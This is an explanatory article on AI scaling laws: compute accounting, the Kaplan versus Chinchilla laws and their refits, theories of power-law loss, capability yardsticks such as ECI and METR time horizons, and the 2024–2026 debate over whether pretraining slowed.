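# Will AI keep improving with more compute, data and parameters, and do multi-agent systems change the answer?

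## What is scaled and how gains are measured

Scaling means improving a system by giving it more of some resource. For language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding agents, the resources are the size of the model, the amount of text it learns from, and the computing power ("compute") used to train and run it. Around 2020, researchers found that increasing all three reduced a model's error in predicting text by a predictable amount, and forecasts of AI progress have relied on this pattern since. More recently, developers have also put large amounts of compute into training by reward, letting models reason for longer, and running teams of models that share a task. Whether AI will keep improving with scale therefore depends on which resource is growing and how one measures improvement.

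### Parameters, tokens and FLOP

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers, its parameters. It reads and writes text in tokens, pieces that average about three-quarters of an English word. During training the model sees a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token; the training procedure then nudges each parameter in the direction that would have made the real next token more likely. The unit for counting this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation, and a widely used approximation gives the total:

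$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is training compute in FLOP, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens.

The factor of six comes from a count in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020). To process one token, the model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so a forward pass takes about $2N$ operations. The backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change, takes about twice as many, bringing the total to about $6N$ per token. The count leaves out attention, the mechanism that relates each token to earlier ones. This is safe only while the model's internal width is well above one-twelfth of the number of tokens in view. For the 1,024 tokens that Kaplan and colleagues mostly used, that threshold was a width of about 85. For 120,000 tokens it would be 10,000, so the formula underestimates the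 compute used by an agent that reads long files with standard attention.

A recent model shows the arithmetic. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Trinity Large has 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for any one token, and its pretraining ran over 17 trillion tokens. The gap between 400 and 13 arises because this is a mixture-of-experts model: a small router sends each token through a few of many parallel blocks and skips the rest. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the consequence with an older model, Mixtral 8x7B, which must hold all 47 billion of its parameters in memory but computes like a model of 13 billion. The number to put in the formula is therefore the active one:

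$$C \approx 6 \times (13 \times 10^9) \times (17 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.3 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

A machine doing a million billion operations a second would need about 42 years for that. Using the full 400 billion in the calculation would overstate the compute by a factor of 31.

Because training compute scales with the product of $N$ and $D$, a fixed compute budget allows either a large model trained on little text or a smaller one trained on more. In *Understanding Scaling Laws in Deep Learning*, Weng treats choosing this split as the main purpose of scaling laws.

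### Where the compute goes

A model's first training stage is pretraining, the next-token prediction described above. It produces a base model, which can continue any text but has not been specifically trained to follow instructions or finish tasks. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually follows. The model attempts problems, a scorer rates the attempts, and training makes the successful behaviour more likely. The scorer is often a verifier, meaning anything that can check an answer, such as a test suite or a proof checker. Much of the compute in this stage goes into generating the attempts.

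Running a trained model takes about $2N$ FLOP per token, because there is no backward pass. For Trinity Large, that is 26 billion FLOP. Since pretraining takes $6ND$, a model's use matches its pretraining compute once it has processed $3D$ tokens, three times as many as it trained on. For Trinity Large, that is 51 trillion tokens. A team of agents that processed a billion tokens on one problem would use about a fifty-thousandth of the pretraining compute. However, a developer pretrains a model once and spreads that compute over every later use, while the agents use more compute on each new problem.

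Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, responded to reports that scaling had hit a wall (quoted in Willison, 2024). He granted that larger models were gaining less on hard benchmarks than their predecessors had, but said that one now had to count the compute spent on a model after training as well as during it.

At every stage, compute can go into serial work, where each step needs the result of the one before, or parallel work, where many pieces run at once. Pretraining uses both, since the model processes a large batch of text in parallel and then updates its parameters before taking the next batch. From their fits, Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best use of a thousandfold increase in compute was a model about 155 times larger, trained with batches about 5 times larger and only about 1.2 times as many sequential steps. Later work shifted the balance towards more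 data. The lecture notes *Scaling Laws* describe both options for a trained model, which can think longer before it answers or produce many independent solutions. Parallel work finishes sooner than the same amount of serial work, but someone or something then has to pick the right answer or put the pieces together.

An agent here is a model that works in a loop, taking actions with tools and reading their output. In a multi-agent system, several agents work on one task and exchange or combine results. This mixes serial and parallel computation, because each agent runs its own serial chain while the other chains run alongside it. Any exchange between the chains makes some agents wait for others.

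### Three yardsticks

Pretraining loss is the oldest and most exact measure. It is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each actual next token in text it had not seen. With natural logarithms, a loss of 2 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of about 14%, and a loss of 1.9 means about 15%. Loss falls smoothly with scale. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss on other kinds of text followed loss on the training kind, differing by a roughly constant amount.

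Loss does not measure most of what users care about. It gives a comma as much weight as the decisive step of a proof. It also depends on how a developer splits text into tokens, so the raw losses of two laboratories are not comparable. Loss was not designed to measure gains from reinforcement learning, longer reasoning or multiple agents working together, none of which is meant to improve the prediction of ordinary text.

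Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks, come closer to measuring usefulness, but models usually approach the top score within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, 41 by the count in its overview, into one scale. Epoch AI says the method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different papers. A statistical fit uses overlapping results to estimate every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty together. A model's expected score on a benchmark follows an S-shaped curve that depends on the difference between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and the steepness of the curve varies by benchmark.

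The scale has no natural zero, so only differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In theory, a ten-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but the essay *General capability* objects that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, much as they do for IQ. Epoch AI itself lists two more weaknesses. A highly specialised model can score low despite being excellent in its field, and developers can tune models to popular benchmarks. There is some evidence that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively.

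Time horizon measures AI capability in terms of how long tasks take people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page the evaluation nonprofit updates as it tests new models, describes how it is calculated. Skilled professionals attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long their successful attempts take. It then runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's probability of success to the human completion time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives the model a 50% chance of success.

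The time horizon measures how long tasks take humans, not how long an AI can work unattended, as people often assume. Agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than a human. Their chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. On tasks between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that GPT-5, whose horizon is about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and varied from run to run on the rest. Repeated attempts can help much only with that last group.

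The measure is also noisy at high values. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR regards anything above 16 hours as unreliable on the task set behind those figures. Some tenfold increases are also easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that tasks that take humans 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take them 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

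Measured gains also depend on which tasks are tested. METR (2026), in a note by one of the method's main authors, put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and warned that a 50% success rate is too low for delegating work that is hard to check. METR has since widened its tests. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented the new results in November, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarised press coverage of them. Gains on checkable tasks continued on an exponential trend. METR's staff judged none of the models' designs for new AI evaluations useful, although the best models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year.

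How much this matters in practice is disputed. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, converted ECI scores into time horizons at 80% success and compared them with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. The converted figures were 33 and 41 times too long. Some of that gap may come from the conversion, which relates two imprecise scales. When Epoch AI launched the index, it described its own conversion, about five ECI points per doubling of time horizon, as only a rough match. But a factor of 30 is probably too large to be explained by conversion error alone, and it is consistent with METR's warnings about the difference between clean and messy tasks.

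For multi-agent systems, the most important detail of METR's definition of time horizon is that a thousand separate one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do them in parallel. A team of agents could therefore do a thousand times as much easy work, which would be very valuable to its employer, without increasing its time horizon.

### What "scaling continues" can mean

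The philosopher Toby Ord, who has written a series of essays on scaling, distinguishes three claims that people confuse. The first is that the formula for loss still holds, so a model from a larger training run predicts text as well as expected from earlier, smaller runs. The second is that the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing as fast as before. The third is that each tenfold increase in compute still brings a practical benefit. Any of these claims can fail alone. For example, the formula could hold even if nobody pays for the next tenfold increase, or a developer could pay for it, get the expected loss, and find that customers notice no difference. Ord thinks the formula may well still hold, but that the other two claims have weakened. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he nonetheless expected developers to return to pretraining for some of their gains, alongside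 RL and inference compute (the compute spent when a trained model is in use).

The term "diminishing returns" causes similar confusion. The loss formula is a power law, and in the version that Kaplan and colleagues fitted, loss is proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05, so every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by 0.89. Starting from a loss of 3.00, three such increases give 2.67, 2.38 and 2.12. Each step uses ten times as much compute as the one before and reduces the loss by slightly less. Halving the loss takes $2^{20}$, or about a million, times the compute, which is the basis for Ord's remark to 80,000 Hours that each halving of the error needs a million times more.

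So returns diminish even when everything goes to plan. In November 2024, after press reports that OpenAI's next model had disappointed, the economist Scott Sumner suggested in Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns* that language models were running into diminishing returns. The pseudonymous writer Gwern replied in the comments that returns had diminished from the beginning and that developers had planned their models around the known curve. Gwern's short note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* makes the same point. A slowdown would therefore mean a result worse than the curve predicts, such as a third run in the example above that stuck at 2.25 instead of reaching 2.12.

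Gwern also listed several different things that might have gone wrong. The run might have failed technically, or the model might have learned less than it should have. The increase in compute might have been too small, since earlier generations had increased it about a hundredfold and a tenfold increase should look modest by comparison. Text prediction might have improved as expected without raising benchmark scores, or benchmark scores might have risen without impressing users.

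Gwern's test checks whether results fall short of a scaling law, and of the three measures, only loss has a well-established law that predicts it from compute. People usually plot ECI and time horizon against release dates, so a slowdown in either could come from weaker returns to compute or from slower growth in spending.

Algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute a method needs to reach a given performance, keeps improving. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox*, Ord is unimpressed because a year of such progress cuts the compute needed by a factor of about three but leaves the shape of the curve unchanged, so each further halving of error still requires multiplying compute by the same factor. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI* (Lu, 2026) gives efficiency more weight, arguing that it sustains progress despite diminishing returns. They can both be right about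 the mathematics. A threefold saving every year for five years is equivalent to 243 times the compute, but the gain stops growing if the yearly savings stop.

### The question about agents

Let $C$ be the compute used to train a model, and let $A$ be the compute that a team of agents running that model uses on a task. Does $A$ replace $C$, multiply its value, or add a limited gain?

Increasing $A$ can replace training compute if a weaker model with enough agents can match a stronger one, even as the difference in training grows. It makes training more valuable if the same increase in $A$ helps a better model more. Its benefit is limited if the gain from $A$ levels off, after which only a larger $C$ or a better method improves results. The last two can both be true if the ceiling is higher for better models, and the answer may well differ between tasks with and without a verifier. A fair comparison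 always gives a single agent the same total compute as the team. If ten agents beat one agent that has a tenth of their total compute, the result may show only that more compute helps.

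## How loss falls with parameters, data and compute

Kaplan and colleagues trained language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. Loss followed a power law in each resource as long as the others were plentiful, and doubling the parameters reduced it by about 5%. They estimated that the best number of parameters grows with compute $C$ as $C^{0.73}$, so they advised using most of any additional compute to train larger models. With ten times the compute, the best model would be about five times larger but trained on only about twice as much text.

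That advice is compatible with their own exponents, which apply when only one resource is scarce. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that loss fell faster with data (exponent 0.095) than with parameters (0.076), which seems to favour data. But a fixed compute budget makes both scarce, and Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models learned more from each token. The way to reach a given loss with the least compute was therefore to train a very large model and stop while its loss was still about 10% above where it would have settled.

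Developers followed this advice with GPT-3, Gopher and MT-NLG, which had between 175 and 530 billion parameters and were each trained on roughly 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) contradicted it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion, by about 3.2 times each for a tenfold increase in compute. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same amount of compute as Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Chinchilla had a quarter as many parameters (70 billion) and more than four times as much training text (1.4 trillion tokens). It scored 67.6% on MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, against Gopher's 60.0%.

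The comparison was imperfect because Chinchilla also used a better optimiser (the algorithm that turns each error into parameter updates) and, with four times the text, was more likely to have seen some test material. But in a smaller test at $10^{21}$ FLOP, a model of 2.8 billion parameters also beat one of 4.7 billion, the size that Kaplan's rule recommended.

### Why the two laws disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. The learning rate sets how far each update moves the parameters, and developers usually lower it towards the end of a run, which brings the loss down. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule length for every run. Partway through a long schedule, a model's loss is higher than it would be if the schedule had ended there, so their results understated how well models do after short runs.

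The explanation is plausible but turned out not to be the main one. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced Kaplan's result on two datasets and then removed its causes one by one. Three mattered: the original count left out the compute used by the last layer, the warm-up period was too long for small models, and the optimiser settings were not adjusted for scale. Correcting these produced Chinchilla's law, and careful decay of the learning rate was not essential.

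The last-layer problem shows that a counting convention that looks harmless can change a scaling exponent. Kaplan and colleagues excluded the table that links each vocabulary entry to the model's internal numbers, because their curves looked cleaner without it. A model with 12 layers and a width of 768 has 85 million parameters by their count, and the table adds 39 million. With 48 layers and a width of 1,600, the count is 1.47 billion and the table adds only 80 million. The omitted share shrinks as models grow, so the counted size rises faster than the true size. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) found the same effect on the loss curve itself, where Kaplan's formula fits better without the table's compute and Chinchilla's fits better with everything counted.

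### The formula and the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one equation:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Here $L$ is the pretraining loss, and $N$ and $D$ are parameters and training tokens as before. $E$ is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because several words can reasonably follow most stretches of text. The second term is the extra loss from having only $N$ parameters, which would remain even with perfect training. The third is the extra loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited sample. $A$ and $B$ set the size of these two terms, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how fast they shrink as $N$ and $D$ grow.

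To find the best split, fix the budget $C = 6ND$ and substitute $D = C/6N$:

$$L(N) = E + A N^{-\alpha} + B\left(\frac{6N}{C}\right)^{\beta}$$

A larger $N$ now reduces the second term and raises the third, because a larger model leaves compute for less text. At the minimum the two effects cancel. Setting the derivative with respect to $N$ to zero and multiplying by $N$ gives

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

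In words, a 1% increase in parameters must reduce the loss by as much as a 1% increase in data. Replacing $D$ once more and solving for $N$:

$$N_{\text{opt}} = G\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad D_{\text{opt}} = \frac{1}{G}\left(\frac{C}{6}\right)^{\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\beta}}, \qquad G = \left(\frac{\alpha A}{\beta B}\right)^{\frac{1}{\alpha+\beta}}$$

If $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are equal, both exponents are one half and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every scale. The rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter comes from this result.

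### What the constants predict

The published constants were $E = 1.69$, $A = 406.4$, $B = 410.7$, $\alpha = 0.34$ and $\beta = 0.28$. For Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens they give

$$L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 \approx 1.94$$

Training with ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens takes 100 times the compute. The second term then falls to 0.038 and the third to 0.086, which brings the loss down to 1.81. The total loss drops by only 6%, but the part above the floor halves, from 0.25 to 0.12.

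The estimate that each halving of error takes a million times more compute comes from Kaplan's law, which has no floor. In the Chinchilla formula, the total loss can never halve from 1.94, but the part above the floor halves with each roughly 90-fold increase in compute, if the compute is divided well between parameters and data. Which measure better describes progress depends on how much the last few hundredths of loss matter. Kaplan and colleagues themselves suggested that distance from the floor might be the more meaningful measure, and that a small reduction in it could greatly improve quality.

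However, the constants were slightly wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered data on 240 of the training runs from the colours of the dots in a published chart and refitted the formula. The original fit implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas the other two methods in the 2022 paper implied about 20, which is also the ratio used to train Chinchilla. The reported uncertainty range was also so narrow that justifying it would have taken about 600,000 training runs. One of the 2022 paper's lead authors traced the problem to a setting that made the fitting program stop too early. Rounding added to the error, because writing $\beta$ as 0.28 instead of 0.2849 inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical dataset.

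| | 2022 constants | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor $E$ | 1.69 | 1.82 |
| Exponents $\alpha$, $\beta$ | 0.34, 0.28 | 0.35, 0.37 |
| Parameter term, 70 billion parameters | 0.083 | 0.081 |
| Data term, 1.4 trillion tokens | 0.163 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Predicted loss with ten times as much of both | 1.81 | 1.89 |

The original fit and the refit give nearly the same loss for Chinchilla, since both come from runs of similar scale, but they differ on how much further loss can fall. The refit has a higher floor, which leaves 0.16 of removable loss instead of 0.25, but that remainder shrinks faster, halving with about 50 times the compute. The refit also corrects the split between parameters and data. For Chinchilla's compute budget, it gives an optimal size of about 73 billion parameters, almost exactly the size of the model Hoffmann and colleagues built.

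The refitted formula also gives an estimate of how much extra compute Kaplan's earlier advice would require. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) converts Kaplan's rule into the same units. At Chinchilla's budget, the converted rule gives a model with about 800 billion parameters trained on 120 billion tokens. The refitted formula predicts a loss of 2.04 for that model, which a well-balanced run would reach with less than a sixth of the compute. The exact factor is uncertain because this extrapolates Kaplan's rule far beyond the models it was based on, but on any reasonable estimate, following the rule would waste a lot of compute.

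### Why developers train past the optimum

"Compute-optimal" refers only to training compute. Running the finished model takes $2N$ FLOP per token, which depends only on its size, $N$. Hoffmann and colleagues listed needing less compute to run as a benefit of Chinchilla's smaller size, and the same reasoning justifies training models much smaller than their formula recommends.

By the refitted formula, a model half Chinchilla's size, with 35 billion parameters, would need about 3.6 trillion training tokens, or 104 per parameter, to match Chinchilla's loss. Training it would take 30% more compute than training Chinchilla, but running it would take half as much per token. The smaller model would therefore use less compute overall once users had run more than about 2.5 trillion tokens through it. A popular chatbot or a large fleet of agents would reach that total quickly. Reinforcement learning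 strengthens the case for a smaller model because the model has to generate many attempts during training.

More text can make up for a smaller model only up to a point. A model a quarter of Chinchilla's size would need about 21 times the text and five times the training compute to match it. A model below about 11 billion parameters could not match it with any amount of text, because the parameter term alone would exceed Chinchilla's entire removable loss. The formula also assumes that every token is new to the model, but the supply of new text is finite.

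Trinity Large, the mixture-of-experts model described earlier, shows that practice has moved beyond the Chinchilla ratio of about 20 training tokens per parameter. It was trained on 17 trillion tokens, which is 1,300 for each parameter active on a given token, or 42 if all parameters are counted. The Chinchilla experiments used dense models, in which every parameter is active on every token, so it is unclear which of these ratios to compare with 20, but both are higher.

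Whether the formula still works that far from the optimum is a fair question. Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Scale Reliably with Over-Training and on Downstream Tasks*, found that scaling stays predictable for overtrained models. Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, agree that a law exists but think the Chinchilla formula has the wrong shape. Because it simply adds a parameter term and a data term, it implies that extra data helps a small model exactly as much as a large one. In two large sets of training runs this was false: increasing both together reduced the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. The resulting errors are small for balanced models and reach several percent for very lopsided ones. Their remedy is to raise the sum of the two terms to a fitted power, $k$, before adding the floor:

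$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}$$

With $k = 1$ this is the Chinchilla formula. Letting $k$ vary cut the average error on larger models or longer runs by more than half on both sets. For runs larger in both respects, the error fell from 5.2% to 0.7% on one set but only from 2.5% to 2.3% on the other. So the extra exponent clearly improves predictions when only model size or run length increases, but it is less clear that it does when both increase.

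### Why the curve is a power law

There is no agreed explanation for why loss follows a power law. Weng still describes scaling laws as an empirical finding in her June 2026 overview, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, treats the power law as a local model of the data rather than a universal theorem. Older theory often predicted an exponent of 1 or 1/2 for training data, according to Epoch AI's *Scaling Laws Literature Review*, but the exponent measured in 2022 was 0.28. At that exponent, halving the data term takes about twelve times as much text, compared with four times at 1/2.

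The most popular explanation is that the power law comes from the data. Language contains many facts and skills, a few common and most rare, and a model learns the common ones first. Suppose lacking the $k$-th most important skill adds to the loss in proportion to $k^{-1.3}$, and the model has learned the first $n$. The skills it hasn't learned then add a total loss proportional to $n^{-0.3}$, so learning ten times as many skills halves the remaining loss. How quickly skills get rarer determines the exponent.

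Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, turned a related idea into a prediction with no free parameters. They start from how far back in a text a model can usefully look. The statistical link between two tokens weakens with the distance $n$ between them, roughly as $n^{-r}$. In a sample of $D$ tokens, random noise hides any link weaker than about $D^{-1/2}$. The furthest distance at which a model can learn anything is therefore where the two are equal:

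$$n^{*} \propto D^{1/(2r)}$$

Seeing further back makes the next token easier to predict. If the remaining excess uncertainty falls as $n^{-g}$, the excess loss falls as

$$L - E \propto (n^{*})^{-g} \propto D^{-g/(2r)}$$

Both $r$ and $g$ are properties of the text. Cagnetta and colleagues measured them on a dataset of simple generated stories and another of Wikipedia articles, and the predicted slopes closely matched those of models they trained from scratch. This improves on earlier theories, which could explain why there was a slope but could not calculate it for real text. However, the models and datasets were small, and the derivation assumes that a model quickly learns everything within its usable distance.

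In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue for a rival view, that today's architecture fixes the exponents, whatever the text. They say the loss from unfinished training falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. They attribute this to softmax, the function that turns a model's raw scores into probabilities. As its predictions get more confident, the signal for further improvement fades as a power law. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026) found the same exponent in toy models when the softmax sits in a middle layer, as in attention. In Liu and Gore's account, loss from limited width falls in inverse proportion to width because a model packs more concepts into its internal numbers than they can hold without interference. Loss from limited depth falls in inverse proportion to depth because layers mostly do similar work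 and average out each other's errors.

Parameters grow as width squared times depth, so for a well-proportioned model these two effects combine into an exponent of 1/3 for parameters. With 1/3 for data as well, the best split gives

$$L = E + \frac{c}{C^{1/6}}$$

and the removable loss halves with every 64-fold increase in compute. The refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.35 and 0.37, each with a standard error of 0.02, are consistent with that. The evidence is weaker than the match suggests, because Liu and Gore left out the runs with too little training, and their first set of models covered a limited range of widths and depths.

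Training on different kinds of text would help test the two accounts. It should change the exponent if Cagnetta and colleagues are right, but only the coefficients if Liu and Gore are. Existing results do not decide between them. Hoffmann and colleagues repeated part of their analysis on web pages and on computer code and found nearly the same split of compute between parameters and data, but that split depends only on the ratio of $\alpha$ to $\beta$, which could stay fixed while both changed. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reports power-law scaling on random graphs, a simplified stand-in for language that was not built to contain power laws. Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge this result, which counts against the simplest version of the data account. Both mechanisms may well operate, since Cagnetta and colleagues studied models short of data and Liu and Gore mostly studied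 models that see each token once.

Forecasts depend on whether the exponents are fixed. If they are, better architectures and data multiply the value of compute by some factor but don't change the slope, which is how Ord described past gains in algorithmic efficiency. If the exponents depend on the training text, choosing better text could make the curve steeper.

None of these theories predicts where the curve ends. Cagnetta and colleagues take the limiting uncertainty of language as given, and Liu and Gore fit the floor to the data, as Hoffmann and colleagues did. Kaplan and colleagues found that their laws for compute and data contradicted each other beyond a certain scale. They conjectured that the point where the two laws crossed, at around $10^{12}$ parameters, $10^{12}$ tokens and a loss of 1.7, marked the most that a model could extract from text, though the scale could be off by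 a factor of ten either way. The crossing point corresponds to about $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, which Trinity Large has already passed. It also depended on their recommendation to add data slowly, so it was probably a result of splitting compute wrongly between parameters and data. Their loss of 1.7 is close to Chinchilla's floor of 1.69, but this looks like a coincidence because the two groups used different text and different tokens.

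Loss may not have a single floor. Cagnetta and colleagues note that the next token becomes more predictable as more of the preceding text is available, so a model that reads 100,000 tokens of context has a lower floor than one that reads 2,000.

### How fits mislead

Over a short range, a loss curve with a floor looks much like a power law without one. Under the refitted Chinchilla formula, with compute always split optimally between parameters and data, total loss at $10^{20}$ FLOP falls like a pure power law with an exponent of 0.05. That budget is within the range that Kaplan and colleagues studied, and the exponent matches theirs. At Chinchilla's budget, the apparent exponent is 0.014. Extending the earlier trend would therefore have predicted far too low a loss, even though loss was still following the same formula. *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes*, published soon after Chinchilla,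 plots the Kaplan and Chinchilla laws, which are similar over part of the range and very different beyond it. The Kaplan curve falls below 1.69, the floor in the original Chinchilla fit, at about $7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, just above Chinchilla's budget, and continues to fall.

The data barely constrain the formula's floor, $E$. Besiroglu and colleagues put its standard error at 0.03, a third of the total improvement their formula predicts from 100 times Chinchilla's compute. Trends can also change within the range of the data. When Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the smallest, middle and largest thirds of their results separately, they got different forecasts, and the fit to the larger runs predicted smaller optimal models than the overall fit did.

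The method for finding the best model size can itself introduce a bias. One common approach is to train models of many sizes with the same compute, plot loss against the logarithm of size, and take the minimum of a fitted parabola as the best size. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) examines the systematic errors that result. A parabola is only accurate near the minimum. The real curve is steeper on one side whenever $\alpha$ and $\beta$ differ, so samples spread over a wide range can shift the fitted minimum away from the true one. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer surveyed published scaling laws in *(Mis)Fitting* (2025) and found that researchers differ in which equation they fit, how they train the models and how they do the fitting, and that any of these differences can change the conclusion.

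Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, measured how much predictions can vary between fits that match the data equally well. They took four published sets of training runs, including Llama 3's and the reconstructed Chinchilla data, and fitted the formula in the standard way. They then searched for other constants that matched the same runs at least as well, and extended all the curves to 300 times the largest training compute. The resulting estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by factors of 14 to 146. Part of that spread came from poor fitting, since the standard procedure had missed the best available fit by between 2% and 180%. But careful fitting does not remove all of it. On artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75.

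Developers extrapolate less far than that when they can, and usually along one fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, which constrains the forecast somewhat. Even so, the improved formula of Videau and colleagues had an error of 2.3% on the harder of their two sets, which is about 0.05 at a loss of 2. That is about half the total reduction in loss, 0.09, that the refitted Chinchilla formula predicts from 100 times the compute. A laboratory whose next large run missed its forecast by 0.05 would have trouble telling whether scaling had weakened or the forecast had been wrong.

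## Whether pretraining has slowed at the leading laboratories

In November 2024, several news outlets reported that pretraining was no longer producing the gains it once had. The Information wrote that OpenAI's next model, code-named Orion, had improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg described similar disappointments at Google and Anthropic. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who had left that year, told Reuters that the gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Outsiders could do little to check these reports because laboratories treated their loss curves as trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic published theirs in November and December 2026. The curves show that loss has kept falling at both companies, and that it fell faster in 2026 than before. But the 2024 reports were probably right that something had gone wrong at OpenAI.

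### What people believed in 2024 and 2025

In January 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) said that growing evidence suggested pretraining "may be hitting a wall" and that the major companies were turning to reasoning at inference time instead. This mattered for regulation because the United States, the European Union, Britain and China were all writing or revising AI laws, largely on the assumption that bigger pretraining runs would produce more capable models.

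Gwern distinguished between a model whose loss is worse than forecast and one whose loss matches the forecast but which leaves users unimpressed. The news reports seldom made clear which of these failures had occurred.

OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it had called Orion, in February 2025, and the model seemed to confirm that pretraining had slowed. It was OpenAI's largest model yet and cost $75 per million input tokens, 30 times as much as GPT-4o. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned at the launch that it would not "crush benchmarks". OpenAI's cheaper reasoning models, which were trained with more reinforcement learning and generated reasoning before answering, scored higher in mathematics and programming. Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher with early access, wrote that each increase of 0.5 in the version number meant roughly ten times the pretraining compute. He found GPT-4.5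 a little better at everything, in ways that were hard to point to. In April OpenAI announced that it would withdraw the model from its developer service.

According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, OpenAI's team gave public benchmarks less weight because a model trained on much of the internet has often seen the questions, or close copies of them. The team relied on loss on held-out text, including the company's internal code repository, which it kept out of the training data. By that measure GPT-4.5 was the best model OpenAI had released, but nobody outside the company could see the numbers for another 21 months.

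### OpenAI's loss curve

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that most techniques in modern AI only harness an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of text. If so, the quality of the predictor is what to track. Pachocki finally published figures on this for 13 models since GPT-3.5. OpenAI measured them all on the same held-out text from its own codebase.

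overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists the main values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, below 0.8 for later models, and about 0.76 for the model that began producing major results in mathematics. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on both companies' charts, gives further points to three decimal places. The last column below converts each loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the correct next token.

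| OpenAI model | Date | Loss on held-out code | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.904 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased internal model | November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

These small differences compound with every token. If the figures are accurate, GPT-6.2 Astra assigns an average 100-token stretch of this code about three million times the probability that GPT-4 does.

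All the values are far below the floor of 1.7 to 1.8 in the Chinchilla fits. This doesn't contradict those fits, which describe mostly web text split into different tokens. Code is very repetitive, so its next token is easier to predict.

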